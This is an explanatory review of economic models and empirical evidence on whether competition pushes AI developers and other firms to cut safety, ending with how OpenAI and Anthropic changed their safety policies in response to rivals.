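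A firm whose rival has already stopped will keep going as long as advancing raises its profit by a larger proportion than the hazard threatens to destroy. If both firms see each other's decisions immediately, this sets an upper limit on the race, the point where either firm would stop if the other had. Each firm knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too. The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced.

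Competition can greatly raise the hazard at which firms stop. In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a prize that grows with their technology. If they always split it evenly, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If the more advanced firm gets a bigger share, they stop at a hazard between about 0.43 and 0.8, depending on the equilibrium.

With the same profit formula as in the pacing model, the two firms stop when the hazard reaches $\alpha$. Both would be better off with a binding agreement to stop earlier, at $\alpha - \beta$. When safety makes no progress ($g = 0$), these two thresholds are the boundaries of the middle region above. Firms that can slow down and speed up again can restrain each other in that region by threatening to race. A firm that has stopped for good cannot make that threat, so its rival carries on. Fudenberg and Koh therefore expect that letting firms restart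 would support earlier stopping, although threats to restart could also sustain a race beyond the ceiling.

Poor monitoring puts the firm that stops first at a disadvantage. Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and can still lose everything in a disaster the other firm causes.

In the paper's numerical example, both firms stopping at once is worth 10 times the current rate of profit to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18 times, and stopping without the rival ever finding out is worth 0.74 times. If the rival takes more than 15 units of time on average to find out, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. Both firms stopping at once is still an equilibrium in that case.

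If the units are years, 15 years is a very lenient limit. It comes from a discount rate of only 10 percent and a hazard rate of 1 per year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. With a discount rate of 100 percent, the limit falls to 18 months.

When news travels faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example, but each would like the other to stop first. The end of the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each side hopes to outlast the other and both lose by waiting. With an average delay of one year, a firm that stops first gets 4.7, and the one that keeps going until it hears the news gets 6.9. With an average delay of a month, the figures are 9.1 and 9.6. Faster monitoring reduces the reward for holding out, so the firms hold out for less time. In general, once monitoring is fast enough, the amount by which they are expected to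 overshoot the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh extend the same example to firms that suspect their rival will never stop, whatever it sees. With an average delay of two years, every equilibrium is an endless race if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, willing firms may either stop together immediately or race forever. Above 17 percent, a willing firm would rather stop first than race forever, and two willing firms become less likely to race forever as the percentage rises. These thresholds are low because the technology in the example is so dangerous that even a small chance of ending the race makes stopping worth the risk.

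When firms are unsure whether their rivals are willing to stop, faster monitoring can make a race harder to end. Two willing firms might stop at an agreed moment without waiting for proof, but if proof comes quickly, each is tempted to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8 percent, the agreed stop is an equilibrium only when proof takes more than about 2.3 years on average. Stopping first is worthwhile only when proof takes less than about 0.6 years on average. At any average delay in between, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.

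More danger does not always bring more restraint. It does in *Racing to Ruin* because stopping removes the danger, and in the pacing model because safety catches up during a pause. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after everyone has stopped. A firm then has to live with the present hazard in any case, and stopping only prevents it from rising further. The firm stops if

$$\alpha \le \frac{\lambda'}{r + \lambda},$$

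where $\lambda$ is the hazard, $\lambda'$ is how fast it rises as the technology advances, and $r$ is the discount rate. Take $\alpha = 0.5$, $r = 0.1$ and $\lambda' = 0.2$. At a hazard of 0.1 the right-hand side is 1, so the firm stops. At a hazard of 0.9 it is 0.2, so the firm races on. It expects to lose everything soon anyway and has little left to protect. Warnings that disaster is likely whatever developers do could therefore encourage them to race, while evidence that slowing down would prevent it gives them a reason to slow down.

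### When rivals disagree about the danger

In each of the three models, there is a range of danger in which the players race even though they would all be better off if they all showed restraint. Below that range, the players prefer racing to mutual restraint, although the race may still be bad for the public. Above it, restraint becomes easier to sustain, provided that it reduces the danger. The players act on their beliefs about the danger, and all three models assume that these beliefs are shared and correct.

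AI developers disagree about how hazardous racing is, and that disagreement can be enough to start a race. In the pacing example, suppose one firm puts the constant hazard of racing at 0.9 and the other puts it at 0.3. The second firm values racing forever at 0.43 and pacing at 0.40, so it races whatever the first firm does. The first firm would much prefer that both pace, but 0.9 is below the level at which slowing down while its rival races makes sense, so it races too.

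It is hard to tell from company leaders' statements which kind of game they think they are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. As Fudenberg and Koh report, he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. A preference for a joint pause fits an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, so it doesn't show whether a company would keep its word once the others had paused.

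## Do more rivals, more information or better safety research make a race safer?

Developers who won't slow down on their own might do so if the conditions of the race changed. A government can allow companies to merge or help new ones to start. It can also pay for safety research, change the price of computing power, or make developers disclose their progress. Researchers have modelled each of these measures, and nearly all can make a race more dangerous under some conditions.

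### What pushes a lab to speed up

Gan models three labs during the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab picks a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5 percent always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Safety knowledge accumulates and makes every later advance less dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business of fixed value and one also wins a prize, which is most likely to go to the first lab to reach the more advanced AI.

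If one of three labs arrived a month later, it would lose 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money comes later and 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize fall. The delay makes all three labs safer, but the lab counts only its own third of that benefit, so it will wait only if the month is worth at least 8.3 percent to the three labs together. If a rule delayed every lab by a month, their odds would not change and together they would get the whole benefit, so the month would have to be worth only 0.25 percent.

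| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the labs' sensitivity to the prize so that they would choose to spend 50 percent on research. We can therefore use the model to work out how much arriving early would have to matter to explain a race like this one, but not whether labs race or how dangerous racing is. Arriving early would not have to matter very much. A lab that is a year ahead of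 two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

The first-mover prize and the shared-risk externality make each other worse, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will take more risk for any given prize. It is therefore hard to say how much each contributes. Making the prize independent of speed closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if this change comes first, but only 39 percent if the labs already count all the danger they add. If the race starts with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent, and the common rule lowers the chance to 3.8 percent.

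Much also depends on how fast safety researchers learn. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual 5 percent cuts the danger of every later advance by almost two thirds. If safety researchers learned nothing, even a common rule would not slow the labs down. On the 69-month path, capability research nearly stops. A rule that could delay the labs by at most a year would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

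One lab can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If one lab slows down only slightly, its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. A very large prize gives a lab with better odds of winning more reason to avoid a catastrophe. With a smaller prize, the main effect of one lab's restraint is a closer contest between the other two, where each month of lead counts for more.

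### More rivals

Gan assumes that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so any change comes from the labs' incentives. Going from two labs to four raises the share of computing power they use for capability research from 11 percent to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 percent to 81 percent. Each additional lab is another rival to take the prize from, and reduces the share of the danger that each lab takes into account.

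If each new lab adds a separate danger instead, individual labs may race less hard as more labs join. The total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, which cover one to five labs.

In that model, new labs bring their own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms and get a similar result. As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety.

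They also find that AGI always arrives sooner if each firm gets more resources. The extra resources make AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe when there are few firms, because the firms can spend more on safety, but more likely to cause one when there are many. The effect on catastrophe risk reverses at the number of firms beyond which they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago Harris (2026) that governments could therefore limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

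A new entrant can still make the race safer if it behaves differently from the others. The same economists find that a public AI project that puts safety first could encourage private firms to be more cautious. They also expect rivals to slow down if a private firm credibly commits to doing so, whereas in Gan's model the rivals might speed up.

Mergers have a drawback that Gan's model leaves out. They would put a very powerful technology in fewer hands, which makes it easier for a few insiders to misuse it.

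### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

A government could also make developers disclose how advanced their systems are. In Armstrong's model, this usually makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues study two states in a similar race, but let luck affect who wins. If a state's score, its capability minus its precautions, is ahead by $d$, its chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-md}}.$$

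The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. At $m = 0$ the result is a coin toss, and as $m$ grows without limit the leader always wins, as in Armstrong's model. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a state's score.

In their main example, which has high enmity, public capabilities are safer than private ones when $m$ is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Disclosure can therefore do harm even when the outcome of the race is far from certain. At $m = 6$, the leader wins about 65 percent of the time with a lead of 0.1 and about 95 percent with a lead of 0.5.

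After disclosure, a weak state that learns it is far behind stops gambling, but nearly level rivals cut their precautions, as in Armstrong's model. If luck matters more, nearly level rivals gain much less from cutting precautions and quickly become more careful. Weak states that gamble under secrecy adjust more slowly, so disclosure becomes the safer option.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much progress extra effort would bring. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately when a bomb would be ready. On this view, governments should disclose their progress early in a race and keep it private near the end. This is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. If developers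 overestimate how much a small lead matters, they will take risks that do little to help them win.

The states in this model choose their precautions only once. Disclosure is more valuable when rivals can respond to what they see, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

The results so far assume that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. But the loser may also run dangerous tests, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes both states less careful, whatever they know about each other. If both states' precautions count equally towards safety, enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, each may take only half as much care as it would if only the winner's technology were dangerous. This is because half the benefit of a state's precautions goes to its rival if the rival wins.

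### Sharing the research itself

Publishing research goes further than disclosing progress, because it helps rivals catch up. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then advance together, so no lab can improve its odds of winning the prize by working faster. A lab that does more research makes every lab arrive slightly sooner and slightly increases the danger to everyone. Each lab then makes the same trade-off between speed and danger as under the common rule, so the labs slow to the pace that rule would set.

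Real publication would fall short of this. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it does, and one that keeps some research secret has a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control, so the model leaves out harm from criminals or terrorists who use what the labs publish.

Incomplete publication may still narrow the gap between rivals, which makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong's model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a narrower gap can make a race safer if rivals are able to wait. In their model two states gradually learn about a technology, and each can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. A state that learns enough can deploy the technology without risk if its rival hasn't already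 won.

A state that is behind can deploy only a version of AI that it understands poorly. If enmity is high and that version has a fair chance of winning, the state will deploy it despite the risk. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the state can get the same capability from a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the version is too weak to win, the state waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Publishing research that helps a rival catch up could therefore make the race safer if the rival is very hostile and already has a fair chance of winning, but more dangerous if it would otherwise have waited.

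*The IAEA Solution* examines another option, a pact in which a rival gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two is a suitable size.

### Better safety research

Better safety research makes a given technology safer, but it can also lead a developer to deploy a technology it would otherwise have withheld. Stafford and colleagues show that this effect, called risk compensation, can outweigh the safety benefit.

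In the low-enmity example, one state is a step ahead of the other, and each deployment of a version that a state understands well has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The table shows how the results change as safety research makes the most powerful version less dangerous. The last column gives the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model's rules.

| Risk per attempt with the most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
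|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the safer version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the safer version, and both use the most powerful one if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version straight away | 17% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 6% | The same | 6% |

Cutting the risk per attempt from 22 to 16 percent makes the whole race about four times as dangerous, because the states are no longer afraid to use their most powerful version. Further cuts make the race safer, since the states already use that version and can't become any more reckless. But even at 6 percent, the race is more dangerous than it was at 22 percent.

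When a race has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the safest one, so real states might do worse. At higher enmity, states use their most powerful version even when it is more dangerous, so safety research is more likely to help. Autonomous weapons are their example of the opposite case. They say major militaries had held these weapons back for fear of terrible mistakes, and a modest improvement in safety might be enough to end that restraint. They suggest that researchers could sometimes delay sharing safety results until the results would make a large difference, or work on making a less powerful version safe enough to be an attractive substitute.

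In Gan's model, where the labs are already racing, better safety research does help. If that research becomes 25 percent more productive and the labs keep the same pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, the labs' extra speed cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

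Rules that make labs do more safety work have a similar effect. If every lab has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs put all the rest into capability research and the chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent. If the labs also follow a common rule on speed, the chance falls to 4 percent.

The two models differ mainly in whether fear of an accident was already restraining developers. If it was keeping them from using a dangerous technology, a partial improvement in safety can remove their reason to hold back. Developers who were racing anyway speed up somewhat after the improvement, but everyone is still safer than before.

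### The price of computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. If all developers are alike, a higher price for computing power makes them safer only if performance scales up faster than safety as they buy more of it. Using less computing power then reduces performance more than safety. If safety scales up faster, a tax on computing power makes the race more dangerous.

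A government could instead subsidise one developer. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, probably because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it no longer has to hurry. A smaller subsidy usually helps if the developer is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often makes a disaster more likely if it is only somewhat more safety-conscious. In this model, a safety-conscious developer is one that thinks safety is harder to achieve than its rivals do. Subsidies to the most productive developer follow the same pattern, and often don't help if its advantage in productivity is small.

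A government that wants to back the most careful lab would therefore need to know that that lab is much more careful than the others, and would have to judge this largely from what the labs say and publish.

| Lever | Effect on danger | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| More rivals | Usually raises it | The new rivals race like the others. A cautious public project may lower it. |
| One lab slows down | Lowers it a little | Rivals don't speed up much in response. |
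| A common rule on speed | Lowers it a lot | Safety researchers learn quickly, and the rule allows a long delay. |
| Disclosing progress | Lowers or raises it | It helps if luck matters a good deal, and harms if small leads decide the race. |
| Publishing capability research | Lowers it in the ideal case | Every lab publishes everything at once, and misuse is not a concern. |
| Better safety research | Usually lowers it | Developers are already racing. It can raise the danger if fear of accidents was holding them back. |
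| More expensive computing power | Lowers or raises it | It helps if performance scales up faster than safety. |
| Subsidising one developer | Lowers or raises it | The subsidy is very large, or the developer is much more careful or productive than its rivals. |

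## Do people and firms cut safety under competition in practice?

The models in the previous sections assume that developers take less care when a rival might overtake them. Researchers have tested this in experiments where people race for small prizes, and economists have looked for it in the records of laboratories, garages and airlines. Most found some corner-cutting, though several effects are small and the airline evidence is mixed.

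### Races for small prizes

The experiment closest to the AI race models is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company racing one other company. In every round, both players chose between a Safe move of 1 step and an Unsafe move of 1.5 steps, then saw the other's choice. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points (£2), and players who tied split the prize. Each move also earned up to 2.4 points, with more for Unsafe moves.

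Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out their own earnings from it. Unsafe moves made a setback more likely. A player who was always unsafe faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game, and one who was unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and a player's general taste for gambling to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent version, which the researchers added later.

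The rules of the game explain part of this. If two players choose Safe in every round of a nine-round race, the average length, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent version, that move carries a risk of only 10 percent and raises the player's expected earnings to about 99 points. Playing Unsafe once therefore raised expected earnings at every level of danger. But most players chose Unsafe much more often than that. In the 90 percent version, a winner who played Unsafe at the average rate had about a 50 percent chance of losing everything.

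The best-known findings come from analyses that the researchers had not planned. They looked for what predicted an Unsafe move among 338 players from the second round on. For players whose own last move was Safe, the log-odds of playing Unsafe were about 0.6 higher if the rival had just played Unsafe, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

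The regression planned in advance, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, estimates the same coefficient at only 0.28. That multiplies the odds by 1.3 and could be due to chance ($p = 0.057$). Some pairs may have settled into reckless play early and stayed there. The regression counts this as part of the pair's baseline, even if one player's first Unsafe move provoked the other. The true effect of a rival's behaviour could therefore be larger than 0.28, but this experiment can't establish its size.

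The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter in one version of the regression. In a version that leaves out the player's first move, the effect was smaller and could be due to chance. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

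Every player in this experiment had a rival, so it can't show how people would have behaved without one. It also leaves out the shared-risk externality, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether people would be more careful if their mistakes could ruin others.

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) varied whether players competed. Players had to guess a hidden fact, and could either guess quickly or collect more evidence to guess more accurately. Those who could lose the reward to a competitor who guessed first collected less evidence than those who earned a reward for every correct guess. Tiokhin and Derex submitted their design for review before running the experiment, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

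Economists have also run experiments on tournaments since at least the 1980s. In their review of this work, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take bigger risks when they have little chance of winning, or when the winner takes most of the prize. But the results vary with the rules, the player's current rank and their earlier wins or losses. Most of these games also lack a central feature of an AI race, that risky moves both speed up progress and build up danger over time.

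### Scientists who fear being second

People playing for £2 may behave differently from professionals with careers at stake. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first scientist to publish a structure gets most of the credit, but a better structure takes longer. Nearly all of these structures go into one public database, which scores each on how well it fits the experimental data. The scores let economists measure the care a team took separately from the importance of its topic.

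Hill and Stein examined 20,434 protein structures. They couldn't observe how much competition each team expected, so they used a protein's type, its gene, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. Proteins with more predicted citations should attract more rivals. Teams working on proteins near the top of the ranking by predicted citations were over 60 percent more likely to be in a race than teams near the bottom. They also finished about two and a half months sooner, and their structures were 0.7 standard deviations worse, roughly enough to move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to the bottom quarter.

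Important proteins might simply be harder to work on. Hill and Stein tested this in several ways:

- **Size and complexity:** adjusting for these reduced the quality gap by only about 10 percent.
- **The same scientist:** the gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations when they compared different projects by the same lead researcher, so it doesn't arise only because careless scientists choose popular topics.
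- **Scientists with less reason to race:** publicly funded "structural genomics" groups aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. Their quality also fell for important proteins, but by less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which by this measure made other scientists' work on important proteins 0.4 standard deviations worse and more than four months faster.

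Evidence from actual races fits this pattern less well. Teams that had a rival working on the same protein finished their structures about five months sooner than other teams, but their structures were hardly any worse. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, and that actual races are a poor measure of this threat because teams usually can't see who else is working on a protein. This is plausible, and a survey experiment supports it, although the experiment asked only about hypothetical projects. When Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition scientists imagined for a project, those who imagined more planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

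Scientists also seem to overestimate the threat of being beaten to a result. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that beaten teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. According to iSchools, an association of information schools, they were nearly 20 percent less likely to get into a top journal, and the 877 structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed overestimated both the chance of being beaten and how much it would hurt them. People can therefore rush for a first-mover prize that is smaller than they think, and better information about the prize might slow them down.

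Other teams later repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again, but this cost more than it would have cost the first team to take more time. Solving a structure again usually takes a whole new experiment, at about $120,000 each, and Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion.

### Garages that want their customers back

Lax vehicle emissions testing harms the public, who breathe the exhaust, whereas a rushed protein structure mostly harms other scientists. New York State licenses private garages to test cars and fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. But drivers want their cars to pass, and failing a car makes its owner 11 percent less likely to come back the next year. The garage may then lose repair work worth far more than the test.

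*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. A garage's pass rate was 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so one more rival meant passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. One more rival for every garage would have added roughly 20,000 to 25,000 passes over the four years.

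Areas with many garages may also have newer or better-kept cars, so Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. They then looked at cases where competition for customers should matter less. Some garages test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police force or a university, and having other garages nearby did not raise their pass rates. Competition also had little effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

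A difference in the rules for older and newer cars allowed another test. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but some of the car's self-checks then appear as incomplete. The state allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model years up to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass fraudulently. Extra rivals increased leniency more for these older cars than for newer ones. Cleaner cars or better mechanics seem unlikely to explain all of these patterns together.

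Competition increased leniency more at new garages than at established ones. New garages had few regular customers and could not use lower prices to attract more. Each additional rival had a smaller effect than the one before, but leniency kept rising up to the sixth rival.

Cheating continued despite inspections. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, including at least one at every garage, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Garages could still expect to keep their licences, and customers could still look for a lenient test.

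Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. In Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, the researcher Chopra describes a comparison of cars' emissions on the road with the legal standards. Chopra and co-authors found more cheating where competition was stronger, as measured by each company's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead.

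Cooperation between carmakers can also be harmful. In 2019 the European Commission accused BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen of colluding to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. The cleaning system needs a tank of fluid, which takes up boot space that buyers want, and the companies had coordinated to keep the tanks small. Each company might have done more to reduce pollution if it had feared that a rival would do so first. An agreement between AI developers could similarly set a low safety standard that none of them has to exceed.

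### Airlines, and the case for reputation and regulation

Airlines have strong reasons to be safe even when they compete. A crash is almost impossible to hide, and an airline with a poor safety record may have to pay more for insurance and staff and charge less for tickets. Regulators also inspect aircraft and training. If these pressures are enough, competition should do little to reduce safety.

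In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied accidents at 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin, the share of its revenue left after operating costs, with its accidents in the following year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with about 7 percent fewer accidents, which at the accident rates of the early 1980s is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million flights.

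Rose used the previous year's finances so that the cost of an accident could not have lowered the profits she measured. She also compared each airline with itself in other years, to rule out that some managers are just good at both profits and safety, and the link became stronger. For the smallest airlines in the sample, the same rise in margin went with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents, but for the largest there was no clear link. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that inspectors may watch them more closely.

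This is evidence about shortage of money, and competition is only one possible cause of that. Rose's data also include direct evidence on competition. The United States deregulated the economic side of the industry in 1978, and airlines began to compete much more freely, but she found no rise in accident risk afterwards. The government had kept its safety rules, so inspectors still enforced a minimum standard of maintenance and training while airlines competed on price.

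Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated link between profits and safety. *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, from BYU News, reports that airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident became 7 percent less likely. Airlines close to their target were therefore the most dangerous, perhaps because small savings on safety could still decide whether they met it. Similarly, in the static race model, a team is most tempted to cut its precautions when doing so could change the result.

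Customers who can see what they are getting can also push rivals to do better. Bennett and colleagues cite research in which supermarkets and car dealers with more competitors kept more goods in stock. Shoppers who find an empty shelf go straight to another store. Bennett and colleagues contrast this with credit ratings, where the companies being rated pay the agencies. When a third large agency entered that market, ratings rose and became less informative for investors. Competition gave paying customers more of what they wanted in both cases, but only the shoppers wanted something that was also good for everyone else.

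Competition may even discourage cheating if it lowers the expected reward. Felgenhauer's *Competition for publication-based rewards*, a theoretical model of scientific publishing, finds that more competitors reduce the reward each researcher can expect. Faking a result may then no longer be worth the effort, and honest experiments become relatively more attractive. Hill and Stein's evidence suggests that the pressure to be first outweighs this effect, at least for speed and care. Both results can be true, since a scientist who would never fake data may still publish too early.

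### How much of this carries over to AI?

Like structural biologists, AI developers hope to be first and often don't know how far their rivals have got. But while other laboratories can solve a poor protein structure again for $120,000, nobody can redo an AI project that has ended in a loss of control.

Emissions testing is a better guide to who gets hurt. A driver may want a pass even if the car pollutes the air other people breathe, and a customer of an AI company may likewise want a more capable or less restricted model even if it puts others at risk. If AI companies could choose and pay their outside evaluators, the evaluators would compete for business much as New York's garages did, and a strict one might lose clients. It would be safer for a regulator to assign evaluators, or for their pay not to depend on the results.

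Airlines show that companies can compete hard and still have a good safety record, but they had two advantages that AI developers mostly lack. Regulators knew which parts of an aircraft to inspect, and accidents were frequent enough to show which precautions worked. Even so, accidents were rare enough that Rose needed thirty years of records to detect a modest effect. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so a company that quietly cut its precautions might look as safe as a careful rival until something went wrong.

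None of these cases gives a number that applies to AI. An extra garage led to one more bad car passing in every hundred, and the most important proteins were modelled somewhat less well, but no garage or laboratory expected to win its market forever. If an AI developer does expect that, it has much stronger reasons to cut corners. But it may also have more to lose by doing so, because few garage owners feared that a lenient test would destroy their business or kill them.

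## Have AI companies changed their safety decisions because of rivals?

There are too few frontier developers for statistical studies like those of garages and airlines. Most of the evidence consists of individual decisions and the reasons companies give for them, and those reasons can be self-serving. Companies would rather blame rivals than their own wish for revenue when they drop a burdensome promise, and they like to get credit for being responsible when they slow down. Written rules that depend on what rivals do are better evidence, because a company writes them before it has a particular decision to defend.

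In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI progress. The signatories are well placed to know about this pressure, but the statement doesn't link it to any particular decision.

### Rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective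 than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

The last condition sets a floor for OpenAI's safety standard. If two developers both followed this rule, neither could lower its standard below the other's, so they couldn't keep lowering their standards in response to each other. But OpenAI could still respond to one careless developer by lowering a high standard to just above that developer's.

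A rival's carelessness is a much better argument for relaxing protections against misuse than for relaxing those against loss of control. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so once one weakly protected model is available, a second adds little risk. Loss of control is different, because each system can cause a disaster by itself. If one lab's project has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, a second project with the same independent risk raises the chance of at least one disaster to 19 percent.

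OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. But *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the framework, linking to the April 2025 update, to judge that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that OpenAI was still working on a framework for its newer training rules. The clause shows that OpenAI planned for careless rivals, but not that a rival has ever made it lower a safeguard.

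Anthropic went further and dropped a safety commitment from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026. PC Gamer reports that the original policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

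Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so by its own account Anthropic changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do. Hill and Stein found something similar among biologists, who seemed to respond more to the threat of a rival than to an actual one.

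Competition explains only part of the rewrite. Anthropic had also decided that fixed lists of required controls were "overly rigid", because nobody could yet specify which tests and protections future models would need. The new policy also added duties, including public risk reports and outside reviews of them. A newspaper attributed the change to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered that explanation oversimplified but not wrong.

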